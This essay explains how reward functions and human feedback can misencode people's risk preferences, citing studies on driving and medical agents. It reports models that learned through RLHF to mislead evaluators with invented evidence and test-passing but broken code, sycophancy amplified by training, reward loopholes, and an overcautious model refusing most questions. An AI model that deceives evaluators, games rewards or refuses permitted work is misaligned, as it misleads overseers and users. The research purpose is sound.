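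It seems reasonable to reword a question to remove an ambiguity. "Which path do you prefer?" could refer to the result or the decision, and patients still give their own answers if the developer tells them which one is meant. But if the developer trains patients to add up points from the developer's scale, the answers come from the scale instead of the patients. The best remedy is to ask about results and decisions separately and fit a separate model to each set of answers, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest for future work. The developer can then describe the fitted preferences to the patient in plain words and ask whether they are right.

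### What people believe the agent can do

People judging a decision also have to guess what the agent will do next. A short road along a cliff is a good choice for a skilled driver but dangerous for one who drifts. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* reports an experiment on whether such guesses affect preferences. It randomly assigned 259 people to three groups. One group watched a video of a self-driving car that obeyed the law and overtook safely, another watched a car that drifted across lanes and crashed, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one.

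After attention checks, 146 people remained, and the researchers analysed 46 from each group. Those who had watched the crash favoured cautious drives more than those who had watched the safe car (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A randomly chosen person who saw the crash would be more cautious than a randomly chosen person who saw the safe car about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

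The groups judged the same kinds of drive, so a reward model would wrongly attribute the difference to how much people value caution. If the company later improved the car, people might no longer want the caution the car had learned from them.

The researchers argue that people should ideally judge actions by what the agent will be able to do after training. They tested this in a simulated grid with two cliff squares, varying how often the agent slipped into a random move and how often the feedback assumed it would. An agent that never slipped scored 7.92 points on average when the feedback assumed no slips, but 3.47 when it assumed that half of all moves were random. An agent that moved at random half the time scored −7.36 with the correct assumption and −8.45 when the feedback assumed no slips. Underrating a capable agent lowered the score more than overrating a clumsy one, though this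 depends on how bad the cliff is. The correct assumption was not always best, since an agent that slipped 10% of the time did better when the feedback assumed it never slipped.

One proposal is to tell people about the agent's known limits, or to show them its current behaviour at intervals while they give feedback. The second option seems more practical, because nobody knows in advance how good the agent will become. But the examples shown have to be representative. If a company showed customers only its self-driving car's best drives, they would express preferences for riskier driving than they otherwise would.

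### When evaluators see only part of what happened

In an early experiment, people judged videos of a simulated robot hand to train it to grasp a ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports that they sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as if it was holding it. A reviewer who reads a patient's chart is in a similar position, because the chart contains only what someone measured.

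Suppose a drug causes internal bleeding in 20% of patients, and the agent decides whether to order a scan. A patient without a bleed scores 100, one whose bleed is found and treated scores 60, and one whose bleed is missed scores 0. Scanning everyone averages 92 points and scanning nobody averages 80. But reviewers judge from charts, and the charts of unscanned patients don't record any bleeds. If reviewers assume that 5% of unscanned patients have a hidden bleed, they will score those charts 95 on average, and the agent will learn not to scan. It will learn to scan only if reviewers assume a rate above 8%.

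Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, use the term *deceptive inflation* for cases where an agent appears to perform better, and evaluators overestimate it more, than if it had followed the best policy. The agent need not intend to deceive, because training favours whatever looks good to evaluators.

Reviewers can also be too suspicious. Suppose another drug never causes bleeding, and the discomfort of a scan takes 2 points off the patient's outcome. If reviewers suspect a hidden bleed in 30% of unscanned patients, they will value an unscanned patient at 70 and a scanned one at 98, so the agent will order useless scans to reassure them. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*. They prove that if RLHF with unlimited comparisons settles on a policy that is not the best, and could not have settled on the best one, the policy must show deceptive inflation,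 overjustification or both. More feedback of the same kind therefore doesn't help. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

If the developer knows what evaluators see and what they assume about the rest, the algorithm can treat each answer as a judgement of the events the evaluator had in mind. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator who read the log of an agent installing software. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four settings, while the corrected version found the best behaviour in three, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the log of a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so no set of answers could reveal what the evaluator thought of suppressing them.

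It is hard to know what real evaluators assume, so showing them more is usually better. Lang and colleagues mention combining many cheap evaluations with a few expensive ones in which evaluators see everything that happened. In the example, the hospital could scan 50 randomly chosen patients whom the agent would have left unscanned. About ten (20%) would have a bleed, so reviewers would stop assuming that only 5% do.

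### Answers that look right

Evaluators can be persuaded by a wrong answer even when they have all the evidence. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured this on two tasks, comparing models before and after RLHF. In one, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to check a model's answer to a question about a long passage. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

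| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. On the reading task, they became better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. On the programming task, they wrote tangled code that passed the students' tests but failed more thorough ones. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not being lazy.

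The language models were small by current standards, and the programming reward imitated human checking but was not learned from it. But when Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness, the models misled evaluators far less often, which suggests the flawed reward was responsible. A clinician with ten minutes to review 20 treatment decisions may be as easy to mislead as the students.

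*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that people can tell an answer with real sources from one that merely looks sourced only by checking the sources. Preference collection usually skips this check because it is expensive. The remedy is to spend more time on fewer cases and to reward facts that someone has checked.

Questioning the agent is a weaker safeguard. If a doctor challenges a dose and the agent lowers it, the agent may have corrected a mistake or just deferred to the doctor. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an outside observer can't tell the two apart. The doctor can learn more by sometimes challenging doses known to be right. If the agent changes those just as readily, its agreement with a challenge is no evidence that the new dose is better.

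### How training magnifies small errors

Deferring to a user's false belief is a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which some models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. People who give feedback may only mildly prefer agreement, but training on that feedback can make a model strongly inclined to agree.

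Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how. Standard RLHF maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. In theory, the result gives each response $y$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\; e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original probability, $r$ is the learned reward and β measures how hard training pushes towards high reward. If all agreeing responses score Δ more than all correcting ones, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{\beta\Delta}$.

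Suppose patients often tell a medical assistant that they can stop their antibiotics because they feel better. The original model agrees 20% of the time. Raters choose the response that agrees over the one that corrects the patient in 62% of comparisons, which corresponds to a Δ of 0.5 under the Bradley-Terry formula. With the same rater preference, the trained model agrees 29% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 4, and 93% at β = 8.

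To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Considering more responses made the model more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others, which shows that optimisation magnifies whatever the reward favours, including accuracy.

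Shapira and colleagues derive a remedy that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. In the antibiotics example, a penalty of 0.5 returns agreement to 20% and leaves the rest of the reward unchanged. They did not test this, but earlier researchers found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty requires a program that can recognise such agreement, and training may lead the model to agree in ways that the program misses.

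Optimisation also magnifies random errors, because a search for the highest score tends to find the options that the reward model overrates. If a reward model scores 100 equally good policies with random errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points, the top-scoring policy will look about 25 points better than it is. With 1,000 policies, it will look about 32 points better. Researchers call it *over-optimisation* when the predicted reward keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving or begun to fall.

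In an extreme case, Wu swapped half of the labels at random, so the data no longer contained information about which response was better. Choosing the top-scoring response out of as many as 64 then gave no real improvement over choosing at random, even though the reward model's scores for the chosen responses rose steadily as the number of candidates grew.

A developer can limit over-optimisation by keeping β low, but the model then learns less from good feedback. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends checking the trained model with human evaluations that were not used in training. This catches errors that only the reward model makes. It is less useful against errors that people share, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators had not seen the models' answers before and still approved more of the wrong ones.

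### Why rare, severe harms are the worst case

All of these errors are most dangerous for harms that rarely appear in the feedback. As with the catastrophe described earlier, a larger sample helps only slowly. If a harm occurs once in 10,000 trajectories, there is a 61% chance (0.9999^5000) that a sample of 5,000 contains no case, and a developer would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one. If people compare the 5,000 trajectories in 2,500 pairs and judge 1% of the pairs wrongly, the data will contain 25 wrong answers but an average of only 0.5 cases of the harm.

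Suppose a car saves time worth 1 point whenever it passes close to a cyclist, but kills the cyclist once in 10,000 passes. If a death counts as a loss of 100,000 points, each close pass loses 9 points on average. But in 61% of datasets with 5,000 close passes, nobody dies and the only visible effect is the time saved. Some evaluators may object because the passes look dangerous, but those who judge only the result will prefer the close passes. Training on that feedback will make close passes routine, and a million close passes will kill about 100 people.

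The reward model has little basis for correcting this. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025) argues that rare situations contribute so little to training that the model's predictions about them tend to be overconfident and inconsistent, which a policy can exploit. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out a similar gap in policy training, where RLHF seldom samples very bad outputs and so gives the language model little practice in avoiding them. It proposes a method that generates more of these outputs during training.

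*TAP* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents doing ordinary tasks in which a hidden feature of the situation occasionally makes an action harmful. The dangerous version of the situation appears in 40% of training runs, and the algorithm reweights each run to match the real frequency. If the real frequency were 1 in 10,000, then 5,000 training runs would include about 2,000 dangerous ones, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.4 = 0.00025. Together they would count as half a run, the number expected without oversampling. The average stays correct but is now based on about 2,000 dangerous runs instead of one or none.

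Training on the average reward made agents too aggressive, and a larger penalty for harm did not fix this, so TAP also gives extra weight to bad results. On three benchmarks, agents trained with TAP did less harm than both the untrained model and one trained on average reward, and they largely kept their ability to complete tasks.

Developers can treat feedback the same way, by staging rare harms in a simulator, having people judge them, and reweighting the answers. They can also state the probability of a harm and ask people directly whether they would accept the risk, as in the arthritis survey, although people may overstate their tolerance when the harm is imaginary. Both approaches cover only harms that someone has already thought of.

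## Testing an agent's risk tolerance before it is used

Every reward function implies a risk tolerance, whether or not anyone chose it. A developer can calculate that tolerance before training an agent and compare it with the risks people accept. Knox and colleagues showed how to do this for self-driving cars in their 2021 study of reward design.

### When driving is no better than staying parked

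The calculation uses three trips. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it stays parked, and in the third it crashes halfway. The tester adds up the rewards for each trip to get its return $G$, then finds the probability of success $p$ at which setting out is exactly as good as staying parked:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

This is a standard gamble, applied to a reward function instead of a patient. Suppose arriving earns 1 point, staying parked earns 0 and a crash costs 100. Then 0 = p − 100(1 − p), so $p$ is 100/101, which means 100 successful trips for every crash. If each trip is 10 km long, the car covers 1,000 km on the successful trips and 5 km on the one that ends in a crash. Driving therefore breaks even at 1,005 km per collision. The general formula is

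$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{trip length}$$

Even with a penalty 100 times as large as the reward for arriving, someone who drove 15,000 km a year at the break-even rate would crash about 15 times a year. The designer would have to raise the penalty to about 50,000 to move the break-even point to one crash per 500,000 km. The break-even point also depends on the length of the trip. With the original penalty and reward, it is about one crash per 100 km for a 1 km trip.

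For comparison, Knox and colleagues used police-reported collisions among US drivers. Drivers aged 50 to 60 had the fewest per kilometre and those aged 16 and 17 had the most. They estimated the rate for 16- and 17-year-olds over the legal alcohol limit by multiplying the sober teenagers' crash risk by 37. US law lets teenagers drive but forbids drunk driving, so the rates for sober and drunk teenagers roughly bound the risk that society tolerates. The bounds are imprecise partly because many minor collisions are never reported to the police.

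### What nine driving rewards accepted

Knox and colleagues could calculate the returns for nine published driving rewards. They first checked whether each reward ranks two trips in the order that nearly everyone would. Seven of the nine gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked. Under those seven, staying parked is never the better choice, however high the crash rate.

A designer can produce this result by accident. Suppose a car loses 1 point for every second before it arrives, and 100 points for a crash, which ends the trip. If something blocks the road for more than 100 seconds, the car loses fewer points by crashing into it than by waiting. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, warned that driving rewards still had this flaw, and called for a standard way to validate them.

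The other two rewards ranked the trips correctly but failed the indifference-point test. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving was still worthwhile for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for legally drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. The rewards came from research papers published by 2021, and the findings don't describe the cars that companies operate today.

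One objection is that a large penalty can stop an agent from learning to drive. Suppose a completed trip earns 1 point and an inexperienced agent crashes on one trip in 20. With a crash penalty of 100, driving earns an average of about −4 points per trip, so the agent learns to stay parked and never improves. With a penalty of 10, driving earns an average of 0.45 points, so the agent keeps practising.

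Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the agent improves. Once the agent crashes on only one trip in 1,000, for example, it will keep driving even with a penalty of 500. The small penalty is temporary, so the final reward still reflects the risk that people accept. If the designer never raises the penalty, the finished agent will accept more risk than people do.

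### How the tests and the rewards have changed

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) later replaced the pass-or-fail result with a score by introducing the trajectory alignment coefficient described earlier, which can cover gambles as well as single trips. In one of the paper's examples, a successful trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise averages 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked.

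Suppose a stakeholder disagrees about that pair but agrees about the other five. The reward then scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, which seems high given that it allows a crash every ten trips. A tester should therefore check which pairs are in the wrong order, especially those that involve severe harm. Still, in a study of 11 practitioners, access to the score made them 41% more likely to pick a reward that produced a good policy.

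Designers have also changed the rewards. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) removes the penalty for running out of time, so that a car can wait when it needs to, and adds a penalty for getting dangerously close to other vehicles. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) keeps an ordinary driving reward but separately limits a measure of risk that combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) gives the agent the size of its crash penalty as an input. One trained agent can therefore drive with different degrees of caution, and a tester can repeat the calculation for each.

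The table applies the indifference-point test to these rewards. It counts only the points for progress, arrival and crashes, and scores staying parked as zero.

| Reward | Successful trip | Trip with a crash | Share of trips that can end in a crash before staying parked is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1 | −100 | 1% |
| Abouelazm and colleagues, crash at top speed | 1 | −1 | 50% |
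| Li and Okhrin, hitting a pedestrian | 25 | −15 | 62% |
| Sisask and colleagues, largest penalty, crash halfway at 36 km/h | 2 | −1 | 67% |

By this measure the newer rewards are still extremely tolerant of crashes, but the agents don't necessarily drive as badly as that suggests. Even a small penalty is enough to make an agent avoid a crash if it gives up no other reward by doing so. Gigaflow, the system whose results Sisask and colleagues set out to reproduce, used similar rewards, and its developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. A weak penalty becomes dangerous when the agent must give up other reward to stay safe, as when the road is blocked. The table also omits Li and Okhrin's separate risk limit, which a tester would have to examine as well.

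### Testing a treatment reward

When testing a treatment policy, the safe option should be the care that patients receive now. Withholding treatment is not safe in the way that leaving a vehicle parked is, because an untreated patient may die.

The blood pressure agent described earlier loses 1.75 points for each step of low pressure during surgery, and its reward is 30 points lower if the patient has a kidney injury. Suppose standard care leaves a patient with four steps of low pressure and no kidney injury, while a stronger drug would prevent the low pressure but might injure the kidneys. Four steps lose 7 points, so the two options have the same expected reward when the chance of injury is 7/30, or about 23%. A developer can put the same choice to patients and surgeons. If they would accept at most a 2% chance, the penalty for low pressure should be about 0.15 points per step, assuming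 the kidney terms stay the same.

The test can also show that an agent is too cautious. If a reward gives 100 points for survival and none for death, a patient who survives with kidney failure earns the same 100 points as one who recovers fully, so the indifference point is 100%. An agent trained on this reward would refuse a treatment with a one-in-a-million risk of death, even if it could spare the patient a lifetime of dialysis.

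If the agent maximises something other than the average return, the tester has to use that objective in the calculation. In the driving example, suppose the agent maximises CVaR with α = 0.1, the average over its worst tenth of trips. Driving then scores the same as staying parked when one trip in 1,010 ends in a crash, which is about 10,100 km per collision. With the same reward, an agent that maximises the average return would break even at about ten times that crash rate.

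### Why a sound reward is not enough

An agent may fail to learn the behaviour its reward favours. Abouelazm and colleagues designed a reward that reduced collisions by 21% on average compared with earlier rewards, but cars trained with it still crashed in 38.8% of runs in dense traffic. An agent can also misjudge the odds. If it estimates a drug's risk of death at 1% when the true figure is 3%, it will exceed a 2% limit even though its reward encodes that limit correctly.

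The test also misses loopholes, because it covers only the outcomes the tester thought to include. In the simulator Sisask and colleagues used, a car lost points for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection. Some cars learned to avoid the penalty by going round the line through the oncoming lane. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Knox and colleagues suggest confirming such a loophole by calculating the return for the observed trip and for a version with only the bad behaviour removed. If the observed trip scores higher, the reward encourages the behaviour.

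### Language models that follow the expected value

A tester can also infer an agent's risk tolerance from the choices it makes, without access to the reward. In November 2026, Mikaelson and colleagues tested language models this way, using gambles over tokens. The basic question offers a choice between a 50–50 chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The sure amount at which a model switches from the gamble to the sure option is its *certainty equivalent*. For a risk-neutral model, the estimate is about 9.5 instead of 10, because the sure amounts rise in whole tokens and the model switches between 9 and 10.

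The researchers asked each question 50 times to measure how much the answers varied by chance. They also changed details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options, and tried 37 rewordings and 31 added sentences of little relevance. The certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 varied by less than 0.04 tokens between repeats and by less than 0.2 when the details changed. Claude Opus 5's answers were less stable, with a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens between repeats and a shift of about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or separately.

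Newer models are also closer to risk neutrality. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.6 for GPT-4.1 to 9.3 for GPT-5.1 and 9.5 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues think the two trends are connected, because a model that calculates the expected value and follows it will give the same answer however the question is worded. Older models could usually do the calculation too, but they more often let the details of the scenario outweigh it. Among replies that chose the option with the higher expected value, 35% of GPT-4o's discussed only the numbers, compared with 93% of GPT-5.6's. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found a similar difference between reasoning models and conversational ones, and suggests that training in mathematical reasoning is a key cause.

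The models were not always risk-neutral. As the average value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 went from risk-neutral to giving up about 8% of that value for certainty, while the share Claude Sonnet 5 gave up rose from 10% to 24%. In 13 realistic scenarios, Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six. The other models were mostly near neutral, although GPT-5.6 and Gemini became cautious when choosing an investment for teachers' pensions. Opus 5.5 refused too many questions to be scored. In a scenario about how much autonomy an AI should have, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

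### Why this matters to a cautious user

Suppose an agent must choose between a sure $9,000 and a 50–50 chance of $20,000 or nothing for a retired client with a square-root utility for money. The client values the gamble at $5,000. A risk-neutral agent values it at $10,000 and takes it, which leaves the client the equivalent of $4,000 worse off. If the agent is also very stable, rewording the request won't change its choice. A trial with small sums may not predict what the agent does with the client's savings, because many models' caution changes with the stakes.

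The client could tell the agent to be cautious, but this may not be enough. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues tested whether models could match the risk preferences of different personas. The models did reasonably well in simple settings and worse in complex ones. A client who wants to take more risk may find the agent too cautious. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse, and that this caution persisted despite prompts meant to change it.

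The benchmark by Mikaelson and colleagues used only hypothetical gambles with even odds. It therefore cannot show how a model treats a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, or whether a model that controls a real account would act consistently with its answers.

### Separating caution from a misreading of the danger

An agent that takes a dangerous action may have accepted the risk or failed to notice it. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. They gave six models and 100 people three tasks: flying a simulated drone in wind, assigning an urgency level to patients, and dividing money between investments. In each task, the model or person rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. A model or person that acts more aggressively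 than others at the same danger rating counts as more risk-tolerant.

Five of the six models ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the rank correlation between the drone task and each of the others was only 0.33, which could easily arise by chance with six models. A developer should therefore test a medical agent on medical decisions. Models may also use the danger scale differently, so one that rates everything as dangerous could look bold just because its ratings are high.

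The models covered a much narrower range of risk attitudes than the people did. If that holds for newer models, a very cautious or very bold user may not find a good match by switching models.

According to the University of Florida's *AI with attitude?* (October 2026), the group also asked human experts to rank models by riskiness from decision logs, without telling them which model had produced each log. The researchers found a significant "perceptual gap", and a colleague said that people often misjudge how much risk a model will take. Reading an agent's explanations is therefore a poor substitute for comparing its choices with people's.

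### Checks that need people

Before fitting a reward or a risk attitude, the developer can set aside some of each person's answers, such as 40 out of 200. If the fitted model predicts those 40 well, it has learned something that applies beyond the questions used to fit it. If the developer then adjusts the model to improve this result, the 40 answers are no longer an independent test. In the lunar lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, six of the 11 practitioners saw their alignment score after every change, so a high score from one of them was weak evidence by itself. The independent evidence was how often the trained agents landed on the target.

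An overall success rate can hide the errors that matter most. If four of the 40 answers concern a risk of death, a model can get all four wrong and still score 90%. The developer should report those answers separately, and also test the model on kinds of gambles it was not fitted to. A model fitted to choices about severe kidney damage, for example, should also predict how much risk the same patient would take to cure a milder condition.

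People's own inconsistency limits how accurate any model can be, as noted earlier, and asking some questions twice shows how large it is. If a person gives their considered answer with probability $c$ each time, and slips are independent, their two answers to a yes-or-no question agree with probability

$$c^2 + (1-c)^2$$

If 82% of the repeated answers agree, $c$ is 90%, so a fitted model that predicts 80% of the answers can improve by at most about ten percentage points. The developer should repeat some questions exactly and reword others, as Mikaelson and colleagues did with language models. If a patient accepts a 2% chance of death but rejects a 98% chance of survival, the developer should explain that these are the same risk and ask again before using either answer.

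Finally, the people affected should review the agent's proposed decisions before they take effect. Patients could see the treatment it would choose in a described case, the treatment they would otherwise get, and the chance of each serious outcome. Pedestrians could judge how close a car would pass and how often someone would be hurt. The most informative cases are those where the agent departs from current practice or comes close to a limit that people have stated. The developer can also include decisions that clearly break those limits, because if reviewers approve these too, their approval is little evidence that the other decisions are acceptable.

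Reviewers can't rule out rare failures by looking at a random sample. If they approve all of 300 randomly chosen decisions, as many as 1% of the agent's decisions could still be unacceptable to them, at the 95% confidence level. In a hospital with 20,000 such decisions a year, that is up to 200. The reviewers therefore also need to see staged emergencies in which the agent has to choose between severe harms. If they reject a decision, the developer should find out whether the cause is the reward, the estimated odds or the training, and correct it. The tests should then be repeated, because a change that fixes one decision can alter many others.
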